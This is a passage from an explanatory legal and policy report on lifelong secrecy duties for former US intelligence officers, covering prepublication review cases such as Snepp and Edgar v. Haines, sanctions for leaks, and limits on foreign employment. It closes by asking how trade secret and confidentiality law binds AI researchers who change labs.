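The review of Marchetti's later book suggests that he had a point. The government first ordered 339 deletions but reduced that to 168 after negotiating with his lawyers, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*. About half of the original deletions were evidently unnecessary.

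Marchetti and his publisher sued over the remaining deletions. In *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby* (1975), the Fourth Circuit accepted the argument that a former insider might confirm a published secret by repeating it. The Supreme Court quoted this reasoning in 2022, when it let the government refuse to confirm the location of a CIA prison that journalists had long reported was in Poland.

### Snepp: a book without secrets

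Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, served in Vietnam and resigned in 1976. The next year he published *Decent Interval*, a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam, after letting officials believe he would submit it for review. The government sued him for breach of contract. It conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information.

The trial judge ordered Snepp to submit his future writing for review and imposed a constructive trust on his earnings from the book, which already included about $60,000 in advances. The Fourth Circuit kept the order but removed the trust. It reasoned that Snepp had a right to publish unclassified information, so the government should get only a token sum, plus punitive damages if a jury found that he had deceived it.

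Snepp asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. The government was satisfied with the appeals court's remedy and asked the justices to reconsider the trust only if they accepted Snepp's petition. They accepted both petitions and decided them without the full briefs and oral argument that normally come first. The Court's unsigned opinion, *Snepp v. United States* (1980), restored the trust by six votes to three, leaving Snepp worse off than he had been under the appeals court's ruling.

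Snepp's main argument was that his agreement was an unlawful prior restraint. The majority rejected it in a footnote. They noted that he had signed voluntarily and repeated the promise when he left, and that Congress had told the head of the CIA to protect intelligence sources and methods. Even without an agreement, they said, the agency could have placed "reasonable restrictions" on its employees' activities. They added that the government had a compelling interest in keeping its secrets and in "the appearance of confidentiality", and that prepublication review was a reasonable way to protect both. The footnote does not mention the usual presumption against prior restraints.

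The interest in appearances helps explain how a book without secrets could do harm. The CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, testified that several sources had stopped working with the agency because of Snepp's book and others like it, and that foreign intelligence services had complained. A foreign service that shares an informant's name wants assurance that no American officer will later decide alone what is safe to print. The justices also accepted a version of the mosaic argument, which holds that a single officer sees too little to judge what is harmless.

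The rest of the opinion was about money. Snepp owed the CIA a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty like the one a trustee owes to the people whose property he manages. He broke it by not letting the agency review his book before publication, so the book's contents made no difference. The majority thought that a token sum would deter nobody and that a trial over punitive damages might force the government to reveal the secrets it was trying to protect. A constructive trust, which takes only what the author earned from the book, avoids that problem because the government has to show only that he skipped review and made money.

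Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by two colleagues, thought the majority had confused Snepp's duty to keep the CIA's secrets with his promise to submit his manuscript. Snepp had broken only the promise. If he had submitted the manuscript, the agency would have had to approve it unchanged, so his profits did not come from the breach. Stevens also doubted the evidence of harm. Turner had not said whether the other books contained secrets, and the trial judge had stopped Snepp's lawyers from asking whether any particular source had quit because of *Decent Interval*.

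Stevens compared the agreement to a non-compete, which bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. Judges enforce a non-compete only if it protects a legitimate interest of the employer, is no longer or broader than that interest requires, and does not harm the public more than it benefits the employer. Snepp's promise lasted for life and applied everywhere, which would make most non-competes void. The majority replied that private law meant to preserve competition "simply has no bearing" on a contract the CIA had made to carry out a duty from Congress, an answer that works only for an employer with such a duty.

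The majority and the dissenters agreed that an employee who exploits confidential information for personal profit owes that profit to the employer, even if the employee publishes nothing and has no written contract. The majority thought the duty under judge-made law was, if anything, broader than Stevens did. The radar engineer who quietly uses her knowledge of a secret weakness in her designs may therefore owe her old agency something, although her nondisclosure agreement does not mention use. But a court would struggle to work out how much of her salary came from one remembered fact, whereas it can easily identify the royalties from a book.

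Critics say later judges have relied too heavily on this short opinion. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which later helped challenge the ruling, calls it "a glaring anomaly" in free-speech law. The justices did not discuss which writings an agency may demand to see, what it may cut or how long it may take. The order they approved was also fairly narrow, since it required the CIA to finish its review within thirty days and let it remove only classified information.

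### McGehee: how judges check a redaction

Snepp had not submitted his book, so the justices never had to examine a reviewer's cuts. In March 1981 Ralph McGehee, another former CIA officer, submitted an article accusing the agency of a campaign of deceit to present a revolt by poor people in El Salvador as a foreign communist plot. The article gave earlier examples from Iran, Vietnam, Chile and Indonesia. Four days later the CIA told him that parts of it were classified Secret because they named countries where the agency had bases and gave details of an operation in Indonesia. *The Nation* printed the article without those parts, and McGehee sued.

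Writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, Judge Wald (1983) upheld the cuts in *Ralph W. McGehee v. William Casey*. The trial judge had read the CIA's written explanations in private. Under Wald's ruling, judges in such cases ask whether the agency has explained, in reasoned detail, why publication could be expected to do serious damage. If it has, they give weight to its expertise.

This review is closer than the one in Marchetti's case because the judge considers whether a passage is properly classified. It still favors the agency, since an author often cannot see the secret part of the agency's explanation and has to guess at the reasons he is arguing against.

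Wald also wrote that the government had "no legitimate interest" in censoring unclassified material, and that McGehee's agreement did not cover information he had found in public sources. She left open whether the government may censor information classified as Confidential, the lowest level. McGehee argued that the "identifiable damage" required for that level could be trivial, but the court did not have to decide because his own passages were classified as Secret.

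An author can challenge a slow agency in court, but has to do so before publishing. Going to court takes time, and some authors have lost patience. A former CIA officer who wrote under the name Ishmael Jones published his book after eighteen months of review. His lawyer said that the agency had approved only the footnotes and had let an appeal run for six months when its own rules allowed only one month. "I don't think that this is really a very difficult question," said the judge, who ruled that the precedent from Snepp's case applied, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Wins Ruling in Prepublication Review Dispute*. In 2020 another judge told John Bolton that he could have sued instead of abandoning the review.

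### Edgar v. Haines: a challenge to the whole system

Kaufman, Eidelman and colleagues write in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the CIA received 43 submissions for review in 1977 and 8,400 in 2015. They were among the American Civil Liberties Union and Knight Institute lawyers who sued in April 2019 to challenge the review rules of the CIA, the NSA, ODNI and the Defense Department.

They represented five former officials. Timothy Edgar, who had worked on privacy at ODNI, accepted cuts he disagreed with to avoid delay and stay on good terms with the reviewers. Richard Immerman, a historian who had also worked there, contested the cuts to his book on the CIA and eventually published about 80 percent of the deleted material. Melvin Goodman had to remove a passage on armed drones based on press reports, although he had left the CIA before the drones existed. Mark Fallon waited about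 eight months for the review of his book on torture. Anuradha Bhagwati, a former Marine officer with only a Secret clearance, feared punishment because she had published a memoir about sexual violence and racism in the military without submitting it for review.

The plaintiffs argued that the rules covered too many people and too much writing, were too vague to follow, and gave reviewers almost unchecked discretion with no binding deadlines. They brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a rule as written, for everyone, and did not ask the court to restore any particular passage. To win, they had to show that the rules were unconstitutional in a substantial number of cases relative to their legitimate applications, which was hard to prove from five people's bad experiences.

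The trial judge dismissed the case, and the Fourth Circuit agreed in June 2021. In *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines*, Judge Niemeyer (2021) accepted that the plaintiffs had the right to sue because the rules had led them to censor themselves. But he wrote that they had signed their agreements voluntarily and so had "knowingly waived their First Amendment rights" to challenge the duty to submit and its stated conditions. He thought this waiver could largely decide the case.

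He nevertheless considered whether the rules were reasonable. He compared review to a funnel that takes in a broad range of writing but lets out only a narrow range of secrets. If authors had to submit only what they themselves thought was secret, review would miss accidental disclosures. Agencies could also reasonably cover junior employees without clearances, who might still pick up something sensitive at work. Phrases such as "pertains to" were broad, but the rules made them less vague by tying them to recognizable subjects such as military matters. The agencies had target times for review, and slow reviews of a few books did not prove that they generally missed those targets.

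The argument about breadth shows that agencies need to see more than they may cut, which nobody disputed, but not that ODNI needed to see everything its former staff wrote about "national security". In a later filing, the plaintiffs' lawyers gave the hypothetical example of someone who had learned about China's cyber capabilities in the 1990s and now wanted to write an article arguing that Russia's invasion of Ukraine threatened democracy. Under ODNI's rule at the time, she would have had to submit the article for review.

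The decision also departed from the court's own earlier views. In 1972 the Fourth Circuit said that Marchetti kept his right of free speech, and it gave the CIA at most thirty days to answer him. In 2021 it found that the plaintiffs had waived much of that right, and it accepted response-time targets that agencies could miss. It also let reviewers remove classified facts that an author had learned after leaving the government, such as Goodman's material on drones, reasoning that readers might take a former official's word as confirmation.

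The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on May 23, 2022, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Edgar v. Haines*. This left the lower court's ruling in force but did not endorse its reasoning. The 2024 directive on prepublication review has since narrowed what many authors must submit, so the plaintiffs got some of what they wanted after losing in court.

Newer cases have not changed the law so far. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Macmasters v. Department of Defense*, a veteran sued the Defense Department in July 2025 over heavy cuts to the manuscript *Three Faces of War*. He says the manuscript is unclassified and that the cuts left it unfit to publish. Because he is challenging cuts to one text, a judge can compare them with the government's reasons, which was impossible in Edgar's case. It is unclear whether the court has ruled.

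### The cases on the other side

The plaintiffs relied on two older Supreme Court decisions about licenses to speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore theater owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that the film would have passed. The Court threw out his conviction because the state had no right to run such a system without strict safeguards. Snepp had also skipped a review that his book should have passed, but he lost his earnings.

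In *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), a civil rights leader had marched without a parade permit under a law that let officials refuse one for reasons as loose as public "welfare" or "convenience". The Court required "narrow, objective, and definite standards". The agencies' rules for former officials fall well short of what these two cases demand of ordinary censors:

| | Ordinary censors after *Freedman* and *Shuttlesworth* | The CIA after Marchetti's case | Four agencies after Edgar's case |
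|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | A short, fixed period | At most thirty days | Target times that do not bind |
| Who must go to court after a refusal | The censor | The author | The author |
| Grounds for refusal | Narrow and definite standards | Classified information, learned at the agency and not already public | Classified or otherwise sensitive information, sometimes including facts in the press or learned after leaving |

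The third case, *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), concerned a law that banned federal employees from taking payment for speeches and articles, even on subjects unrelated to their jobs. The employees affected included a postal worker who lectured on the Quaker religion. The government has more power over its employees' speech than over other people's, and judges usually weigh the worker's interest in speaking against the employer's interest in running its services. But the Court said that a ban on so much future speech needs a stronger justification than the punishment of one employee. The government has to consider the interests of everyone who might speak or listen, and show that the harms are real and that the rule would directly reduce them.

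In *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues (2022) argued for the government that the justices had knowingly rejected these arguments in Snepp's case, because his petition had cited *Shuttlesworth* and complained of a system covering thousands of employees. The 1995 decision had cited Snepp's case as an example of a permissible restriction. The government also argued that people who accept a duty of confidentiality cannot expect the protection that censors owe to the general public. It acknowledged that a condition of public employment has to be reasonable, but argued that prepublication review met that test.

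The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that nobody can waive objections to rules that do not yet exist. Jaffer, Abdo and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Brief in Opposition for Petitioners*, noted that the agreements contain little about how review works. Agencies set the details in policies that they keep changing, so a person who signed in 1990 may be bound by rules written in 2020. The lawyers also argued that the Supreme Court had applied such a lenient test to a prior restraint on former government employees only in Snepp's case.

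The government is probably right that the justices meant to approve prepublication review in general, because it would be odd to take a former officer's earnings for breaking a promise he had no duty to keep. But a decision that a person must submit his work does not settle how long the agency may keep it or how much it may cut, and the plaintiffs have the better argument on those questions. They accepted that some form of review is constitutional. If they had won, former officials would probably have gained firm deadlines and clearer limits but still had to keep secrets for life.

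### What the rulings depend on

In all these cases, the former officials had voluntarily agreed to secrecy, held positions of trust and received secrets that belonged to the government.

The agreement mattered most in Edgar's case, where the court treated it as a waiver. Earlier judges gave it less weight: Haynsworth would probably have found a duty of secrecy without a written contract, and the justices in Snepp's case thought the CIA could have restricted its employees without one. The signature may therefore be better understood as proof that an officer knew what he was accepting. Marchetti's exit oath also shows that a signature cannot justify every demand.

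The duty covers harmless writing as well as secrets because the employee held a position of trust. In Snepp's case the majority said few government jobs involve more trust than his. The argument is weaker for a junior employee who never had a clearance, although the Fourth Circuit extended it to such an employee.

The bargain looks fair because the secrets belong to the government. Marchetti's agreement stated that he would never have any "right, interest, title or claim" in what he learned, and the government may classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it. An officer gives up the freedom to talk about things he would not otherwise have known. The same reasoning can apply to a private company that works for the government. In 1918 the Supreme Court stopped a torpedo manufacturer from disclosing details of the Navy's weapon to other customers.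 The reasoning is harder to apply to a method that a researcher invents in a private lab with no government contract.

A recent case shows how judges may respond when people sign rules without receiving any secrets. In September 2025 the Pentagon required reporters to acknowledge new restrictions to keep their building passes. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the newspaper in *The New York Times Company v. Department of Defense* (2026). The judge found that the policy discriminated by viewpoint and was unlawfully vague, and he ordered the Pentagon to restore six journalists' credentials, according to The Dissenter's *Judge Refers To War On Iran In Ruling That Slaps Down Pentagon’s Anti-Press Policy*. The Pentagon immediately said it would appeal. The comparison is rough, because viewpoint discrimination would be a problem in rules for cleared staff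 too. But the government could not defend the policy as a condition of receiving secrets, which is how it had defended prepublication review.

British judges have relied on fewer of these elements. In *Attorney General v. Blake* (2000), the House of Lords held that George Blake's breach of contract was enough to deny him the royalties from his memoirs. The contents were no longer secret when the book appeared in 1990, and the lower courts had found that he no longer owed his old service a duty of loyalty. The House of Lords called the remedy exceptional because a person who breaks a contract normally pays for the other side's loss and keeps his own gain. Lord Nicholls noted that the US Supreme Court had reached a similar result in Snepp's case.

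In *R v. Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords upheld a lifelong ban on disclosure imposed by statute rather than by contract. David Shayler, a former officer of MI5, the domestic security service, had given secret documents to a newspaper. He argued that the ban violated his right to free expression. The Lords upheld it because it was not absolute, since Shayler could have taken his concerns to senior officials, or asked for permission to publish and gone to court if they refused. On this reasoning, Parliament can impose such a ban on people who never agreed to it, provided that they have a real chance of getting permission to speak.

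## What happens to former officers who disclose secrets or work for foreign states?

A former officer who breaks her promises can lose her clearance, forfeit her earnings or go to prison. Officials can often choose among several sanctions, but they generally have to prove more to impose the harsher ones.

| Sanction | What the government must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of clearance | Doubt that access is still in the interest of national security | The agency or the president |
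| Seizure of earnings | That the author probably broke the agreement and earned money by doing so | A civil judge |
| Injunction against publication | That the author probably broke the agreement, and that an order would still prevent serious harm | A civil judge |
| Prison for disclosing or keeping secrets | Beyond reasonable doubt, that the accused willfully disclosed or kept closely held defense information | A jury |
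| Prison for espionage | Also beyond reasonable doubt, that the accused passed defense information to a foreign power, meaning or expecting to harm the United States or help the other country | A jury |

### Loss of clearance

An agency can revoke a clearance without going to court or proving that the holder broke any rule. Since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, judges have rarely questioned an agency's view of whom it can trust. The agency normally must give its reasons in writing and let the holder appeal, but President Trump has revoked clearances by direct order, without these steps. Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force under President Biden, lost his access to classified information in 2026.

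A retired general who advises defense contractors may lose much of his income if his security clearance is revoked, while a retired officer who writes novels would hardly notice. Revocation also can't stop people from disclosing secrets they already know, only from learning new ones.

### Seizure of earnings

Under the Snepp ruling, the government can fairly easily take an author's earnings because it doesn't have to prove that the book contains secrets.

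Matt Bissonnette, a former Navy SEAL, took part in the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. He described the raid in *No Easy Day* (2012), which he published under a pen name without submitting it for review. He said a lawyer had told him he didn't have to. In a 2016 settlement with the government, he agreed to give up at least $6.8 million in royalties and speaking fees. Prosecutors had investigated him for disclosing secrets but did not charge him.

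Edward Snowden, the former contractor who gave journalists a huge collection of NSA documents in 2013, published his memoir *Permanent Record* in September 2019. The Justice Department sued him the same day over the book and his paid speeches, because he had not submitted them for review. Snowden lived in Russia, out of reach of the criminal charges against him, but his publisher was in New York, so the department named it in the suit to keep it from paying him. A judge ruled against Snowden that December, and the final judgment in 2020 gave the government a claim to more than $5.2 million. It is unclear how much the government has collected.

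Apart from legal fees, an author who loses his earnings this way is no poorer than if he had never written the book. The threat of losing them probably deters people who write for money, but someone who mainly wants to be heard may already have reached readers by the time the government sues.

### Injunctions

An injunction can stop a book's publication, but only if the government acts in time. It acted too late to stop *The Room Where It Happened*, John Bolton's memoir of his time as Trump's national security adviser.

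After the career reviewer found no secrets in Bolton's manuscript, the White House gave it to Michael Ellis, a political appointee, in the spring of 2020. Ellis decided that it still contained some. The first reviewer's lawyer later wrote that Ellis had never done such a review and took the training for it only after he had finished. Bolton never received written approval, but he published the book anyway.

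The Justice Department sued Bolton a week before the book's release. Judge Royce Lamberth thought Bolton had probably disclosed classified information and had "gambled with the national security of the United States". But he refused to block the book because the publisher had already shipped more than 200,000 copies and reporters were quoting from it, so an order would have protected very little. Lamberth later allowed the government's claim to Bolton's earnings to proceed. In June 2021, under President Biden, the Justice Department dropped the lawsuit and closed a related criminal investigation.

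Injunctions work mainly against authors who announce their plans, as most do, and not against people who quietly pass on or use a secret.

### Prosecution

Prosecutors in leak cases rely mostly on the Espionage Act of 1917. It applies to anyone who willfully gives national defense information to a person not entitled to receive it, or keeps such information without permission. Prosecutors have to prove that the government held the information closely, that its release could harm the United States or help a foreign country, and that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful. They don't have to show that any harm occurred or that the accused wanted to help an enemy. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. People who pass defense information to a foreign government can get life in prison, and in some cases the death penalty.

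Other statutes protect the names of covert agents and secrets about codes and intercepted communications. The law on codes, section 798 of the federal criminal code, is unusual because it also covers anyone who "uses" such a secret against the interests of the United States. A former codebreaker could therefore commit a crime without disclosing anything. Prosecutors would still have to show that she used the secret rather than her general skill, which would be difficult if the only evidence was the quality of her work.

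Sentences for disclosures to the press have usually been much shorter than the maximum. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, pleaded guilty to giving a reporter the name of a covert colleague and was sentenced in 2013 to thirty months in prison. In 2015, Jeffrey Sterling, another former CIA officer, received forty-two months after a jury convicted him of disclosing an operation against Iran's nuclear program.

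A trial can also force the government to reveal the secrets it wants to protect. In 2010 prosecutors charged Thomas Drake, a former NSA official, with ten felonies, mostly for keeping classified documents at home and lying to investigators. They dropped all ten the next year, partly because the judge's rulings would have required them to disclose more about NSA technology than the agency would accept. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and got probation.

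Prosecutors charged Bolton in October 2025, four years after the government dropped its lawsuit over his book. According to the Department of Justice's *Former U.S. National Security Advisor John R. Bolton, II Pleads Guilty*, he had written diary-like notes about his work in office. Some contained Top Secret information, including foreign military plans and intelligence from human sources. He sent them to two relatives through personal email and a messaging app, and kept copies at home. After he left office, a hacker with suspected links to Iran broke into his email account. Bolton reported the break-in but did not mention that the account held secrets.

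In June 2026 Bolton pleaded guilty to one of the indictment's 18 counts, for illegally keeping national defense information, under a deal that limited his prison term to five years. He agreed to pay a fine of $2.25 million, and the conviction also made him and his survivors ineligible for his federal pension. On December 4 Judge Theodore Chuang sentenced him to six months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for five years (Williams 2026, *John Bolton Sentenced to Six Months in Federal Prison*), and his lawyers had asked for probation (The Jerusalem Post, *Former Donald Trump adviser John Bolton sentenced to six months in prison*).

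The charges concerned how Bolton had handled his notes, not the text he published, but he had compiled those notes for the book, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The fine nearly matched the memoir's sales, according to the Washington Examiner's *John Bolton pleads guilty to one count of mishandling classified information* (2026). The government may therefore have recovered about as much as it gave up when it dropped the lawsuit.

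When Bolton pleaded guilty, WDBO reported that his was the only successful prosecution so far of someone Trump regarded as a political enemy. Bolton admitted the offense, so his guilt doesn't depend on the president's motives. But other former officials may well conclude that their risk of prosecution depends partly on whom they criticize.

The prosecution also depended on written evidence. Bolton had learned the secrets lawfully, and his crime was to keep them in notes. Investigators would have found no evidence if he had kept the same facts only in his memory.

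### Project Raven

A former officer can also help a foreign state by doing the work she used to do for her own government, even if she never hands over a document or describes a secret. In January 2019 Reuters revealed that former American intelligence operatives had done this for the United Arab Emirates in a program called Project Raven. They helped the Emirates spy on foreign governments and suspected militants, but also on journalists and human rights activists.

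The Americans first worked for CyberPoint, a Maryland company that had a US license to provide such services. Around 2016 the Emirates moved the program to one of their own companies, DarkMatter, and many of the Americans went with it. There they helped build and run tools for breaking into phones and computers, including one that could take over an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything.

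In September 2021 three of the men, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, made a deal with the Justice Department. They agreed to pay $750,000, $600,000 and $335,000 respectively, cooperate with investigators, accept limits on their future work, and never hold an American security clearance again. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men complied.

Prosecutors had charged them with computer crimes and with breaking export controls, the rules on selling military goods and services abroad. The export charge treated their expertise as a military service that they needed a license to sell, so the government did not have to prove that they had disclosed anything classified. That charge comes closer to punishing people for using what they know than any of the sanctions for leaks. They would not have needed an export license to use the same expertise to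 test an American bank's defenses.

### The limits on work for foreign governments

When the Raven operatives went to work in the Emirates, American law required some former intelligence employees to report work for foreign governments but did not forbid it. Congress added a waiting period in March 2022 and a permanent ban on working for certain countries that December, both now in section 3073a of title 50 of the U.S. Code. This is the only American control on former intelligence staff that applies to the next job, regardless of what the person discloses there.

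The section applies to people who have held a covered intelligence position, which is a post the agency's head has designated because it gives access to sources, methods or other "exceptionally sensitive matters". Contractors and members of the armed forces can also hold these posts. After leaving the post, a person may never do covered work for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria, and must wait thirty months before doing it for any other foreign government.

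Covered work means employment, representation, advice or services related to national security, intelligence, the military or internal security. It includes work for a company that a foreign government controls or largely funds. Under this section, a former CIA analyst could teach English literature at a state university in Beijing but could never advise the Chinese police.

An agency's head can waive either restriction for up to five years, and can renew the waiver, after deciding that the job "will not harm" national security. The agency can revoke a waiver with sixty days' notice. Time under a waiver does not count toward the thirty months. For example, an NSA engineer might leave a covered post at the end of 2026 and, six months later, get a two-year waiver to advise Japan's defense ministry. When the waiver ends in mid-2029, she would still have to wait twenty-four months before doing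 other covered work without a new waiver.

The duty to report continues indefinitely after the waiting period ends. A former holder of a covered post must tell her old agency when she accepts covered work and again every year while she does it. Anyone who willfully breaks the restrictions or fails to report can go to prison for up to five years. Anyone who willfully fails to report also loses any clearance she still has.

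The permanent ban covers only people who held a sensitive post after their agency had issued new rules under the December 2022 law, so it does not apply to many older retirees. Agencies must also give staff between thirty and sixty days to opt out of a covered post after telling them about the restrictions.

Intelligence Community Directive 712, *Requirements for Certain Employment Activities by Former Intelligence Community Employees*, sets out how U.S. agencies should choose the posts. They should consider whether a post needs a Top Secret clearance and access to sensitive compartmented information, and whether that access is lasting or brief. Under the directive, the Director of National Intelligence decides on waivers, and nobody can appeal a refusal. A waiver of the permanent ban requires a finding that refusal would have a "grave detrimental impact" on intelligence operations.

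Congress relaxed these rules in December 2024, when it gave the decision to each agency's head and replaced the directive's tests with the "will not harm" standard. An applicant no longer has to show that the United States needs her to take the job; she only has to satisfy her former agency that the job will do no damage. A former officer who reads only the directive could wrongly conclude that she has no chance of approval.

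The Energy Department, whose intelligence office follows foreign nuclear programs, uses the newer test in its *Requirements for Certain Employment Activities by Former Intelligence Community Employees* (2026), which took effect on March 24. The department took four years to update its 2015 policy to reflect the waiting period. The guidance covers senior executives, other senior-level staff, the directors of field intelligence offices and senior counterintelligence officers. An analyst below those ranks could take a foreign job without a waiver, although she may know more technical secrets than the executive she reports to. Staff who opt out of a covered post may have to transfer or leave.

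Former members of the armed forces fall under a separate rule, *Prohibition on former members of the armed forces accepting post-service employment* (section 989 of title 10 of the U.S. Code). Congress passed it in December 2023, after Western governments had warned that China was hiring former military pilots as instructors. Such a pilot can teach tactics without showing anyone a secret document.

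| | Intelligence staff, section 3073a | Armed forces, section 989 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Former holders of designated posts | Everyone who has left the armed forces |
| Hostile countries | Permanent ban for six named countries | Ban with no end date for "countries of concern" and their proxies |
| Other foreign governments | Thirty-month wait | No ban |
| Test for a waiver | The job will not harm national security | The waiver is necessary to advance national security |
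| Maximum penalty | Five years in prison and a fine | Loss of military pay, benefits and clearance |

The military rule covers far more people, including former cooks as well as former codebreakers, but its penalties are much lighter. A young veteran with no pension and no clearance may have almost nothing to lose under it, although other criminal laws still apply.

People who retire from the armed forces with a pension also need approval before they work for any foreign government. They remain subject to recall, so the Constitution's ban on foreign payments to officeholders still applies to them. Those who work without approval can lose retired pay, but military law has no specific offense for doing so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Government Employment by Armed Services Retirees*.

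None of these rules bars anyone from working for an American employer that serves American customers. An NSA engineer can leave a covered post and immediately join a software company, a bank or a defense contractor. She would need a waiver only if her work there served a foreign government, which the law treats as indirect employment. The law would probably cover a new recruit to a company like CyberPoint. A separate procurement law bars some officials from accepting pay from a contractor for a year after they handle a large contract with it, but its purpose is to prevent corruption.

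Drawing the line here makes sense for an intelligence agency, which most wants to keep its secrets from foreign governments. But none of these restrictions would apply to a researcher who moved between two American AI labs, even if she took every important method with her.

### How well the controls work

The most detailed public evidence on enforcement concerns military retirees. *Foreign Government Employment* (2025), a report by Congress's auditing arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined their applications to work for foreign governments. From 2019 through 2023, the armed services and the State Department decided 203 applications and approved more than 95 percent. The jobs were in more than forty countries and territories.

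More than 1.8 million people were drawing military retirement pay in 2022. Most presumably never wanted a job with a foreign government, but representatives of seven companies doubted that all retirees were following the rules on such jobs. Many retirees may not know the rules. The Air Force noticed more questions and applications after the military's pay office began printing a reminder on retirees' statements in March 2024.

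Air Force officials and two companies called the arrangement an "honor system". The services do not search for retirees who work abroad without approval, and Army officials said the number of retirees would make searching "impractical, if not impossible". The government penalized only four people in those five years. As a penalty, it withholds retirement pay until it has recovered the amount the foreign employer paid. Some officials pointed out that losing this pay may matter little to someone whose foreign salary is much larger than his pension.

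The threat of a penalty still seems to have some effect. Representatives of four companies told GAO that they or their employees had applied at least partly because of it. But GAO could interview only employers who agreed to talk, and ten of the fourteen had people who had been through the application process. Companies that ignore the rules were probably less willing to discuss them with government auditors.

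Intelligence officers can go to prison for violating section 3073a, so they may take their restrictions more seriously. The Director of National Intelligence must tell the congressional intelligence committees each year how many former staff do covered work, and for which employers and governments. These reports would be the best evidence of how the law works, but the section doesn't require anyone to publish them.

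Studies of espionage give some idea of how often former staff betray secrets. *Changes in Espionage by Americans: 1947–2007* (2008), which Katherine Herbig wrote for the Defense Department, covers 173 Americans who spied or tried to. Of those who began after 1990, most had a security clearance and 37 percent did not. The 37 percent includes both former staff who had lost their access and people who never had any and relied on a friend or relative, so the share who acted after losing access was probably well below 37 percent. Herbig's later study extended the count to 209 people through 2015.

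Former staff can still do great damage. Ronald Pelton resigned from the NSA in 1979 with serious money problems, and in January 1980 he went to the Soviet embassy in Washington. He had taken no documents, but he told Soviet officers from memory that the United States was tapping a Soviet military cable on the seabed. They paid him about $35,000. The FBI identified him only after a Soviet defector described him in 1985, and a judge sentenced him to life in prison the next year.

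China has recruited former officers more recently. Kevin Mallory, who had worked for the CIA and the DIA and was in debt, sold secrets to Chinese intelligence for $25,000 in 2017 and was sentenced to twenty years in prison. Alexander Ma left the CIA in 1989 and gave secrets to Chinese intelligence officers in 2001, but the FBI did not arrest him until 2020. Pelton, Mallory and Ma all had a lifelong duty of secrecy and already risked penalties far worse than losing a book's royalties. For Pelton and Mallory, at least, the need for money seems to have outweighed that risk.

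These cases don't show that the threat of prison fails in general, because nobody can count the officers who turned down an offer out of fear of it. Many others kept quiet out of loyalty, or because no foreign service approached them. Researchers also know only about spies who were caught, sometimes decades later. The agencies can't say how many former staff are still under a duty of secrecy, so even a complete list of offenders would not give the rate of offending.

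It is hard to find a comparison group, because almost everyone who learns these secrets has signed an agreement. Comparing how many former officers worked for foreign governments before and after the 2022 changes to section 3073a would not isolate the effect of those changes, because the Raven deal had become public only six months earlier. Any drop since then in the number of former operatives going to the Gulf could be due to the new waiting period, the $1.7 million that three of their colleagues had to pay, or both.

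## What already binds an AI researcher who moves to another lab?

A researcher who leaves one American AI lab for another still has duties to her old lab, even if she has never held a security clearance. Some come from her contract and others from trade secret law, which covers business information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

Unlike the government's agreements, these duties plainly forbid her to use a secret as well as to disclose it. But the lab has to discover and prove the misuse itself, and in California it can't simply stop her from working for a rival in the meantime.

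### Confidentiality agreements

In February 2024 Xuechen Li, an engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, signed an "Employee Confidential Information and Invention Assignment Agreement", a type of contract common at technology companies. The first part is an NDA. The second gives the company whatever the employee invents at work, so a researcher who leaves with an unpublished result in her head usually doesn't own it. xAI also asks departing employees to certify that they have returned or deleted everything confidential, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the litigator Sarah Tishler.

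Like the government's agreements, AI labs' confidentiality agreements often have no end date. But the duty to keep a lab's information secret can end when outsiders make it public, whereas classified information stays classified even after a newspaper prints it. For example, if a university group works out a lab's unpublished training method and posts it online, the lab's former employees can generally discuss that method too.

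The agreements also don't cover a person's general skill, even if she acquired it at the employer's expense. In a 1986 British case, a sales manager named Fowler had left Faccenda Chicken and set up a rival business selling fresh chicken from vans. He and the colleagues who followed him knew Faccenda's customers, routes and prices. The Court of Appeal let them carry on because they had signed no promise restricting them after they left, and without one the law protected only trade secrets and similarly sensitive information.

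An employer can't always escape this limit by writing a broader contract. In 2020 a California appeals court refused to enforce the confidentiality terms that TGS Management, an investment firm, had imposed on Richard Brown, who worked on its trading strategies. The terms covered so much of what anyone needs to know to trade securities that they would have kept him out of his profession for life, so the court treated them as a disguised non-compete.

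An AI researcher's ability to diagnose a failed training run is general skill. The exact mixture of data her old lab trains its models on is probably a secret. Much of what makes her valuable falls between the two. For example, she may have developed a sense of which ideas will work at large scale by watching hundreds of secret experiments. An agency can usually settle whether information is secret by classifying it, since judges mostly defer to that decision. When a lab marks its slides "confidential", a court still decides for itself whether the contents deserve protection.

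### What the owner of a trade secret must prove

Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has let trade secret owners sue in federal court, and nearly every state has a similar law. The owner has to prove several things, but only that each is more likely true than not.

A lab that sues over trade secrets must first identify a secret. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a method or technique can qualify, even if it is intangible, if it is "not generally known" and others could not readily work it out by proper means. The lab must also be specific about what the secret is. The law professor John Villasenor has said that a company cannot in effect tell the court that a rival stole its algorithm while admitting that it isn't sure how the algorithm works.

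The owner must also show that it took reasonable measures to keep the secret. xAI told the court that it limited access to its model's code to a small group, required extra login steps and watched for unusual downloads. A lab that lets every employee read every experiment may have a weaker claim.

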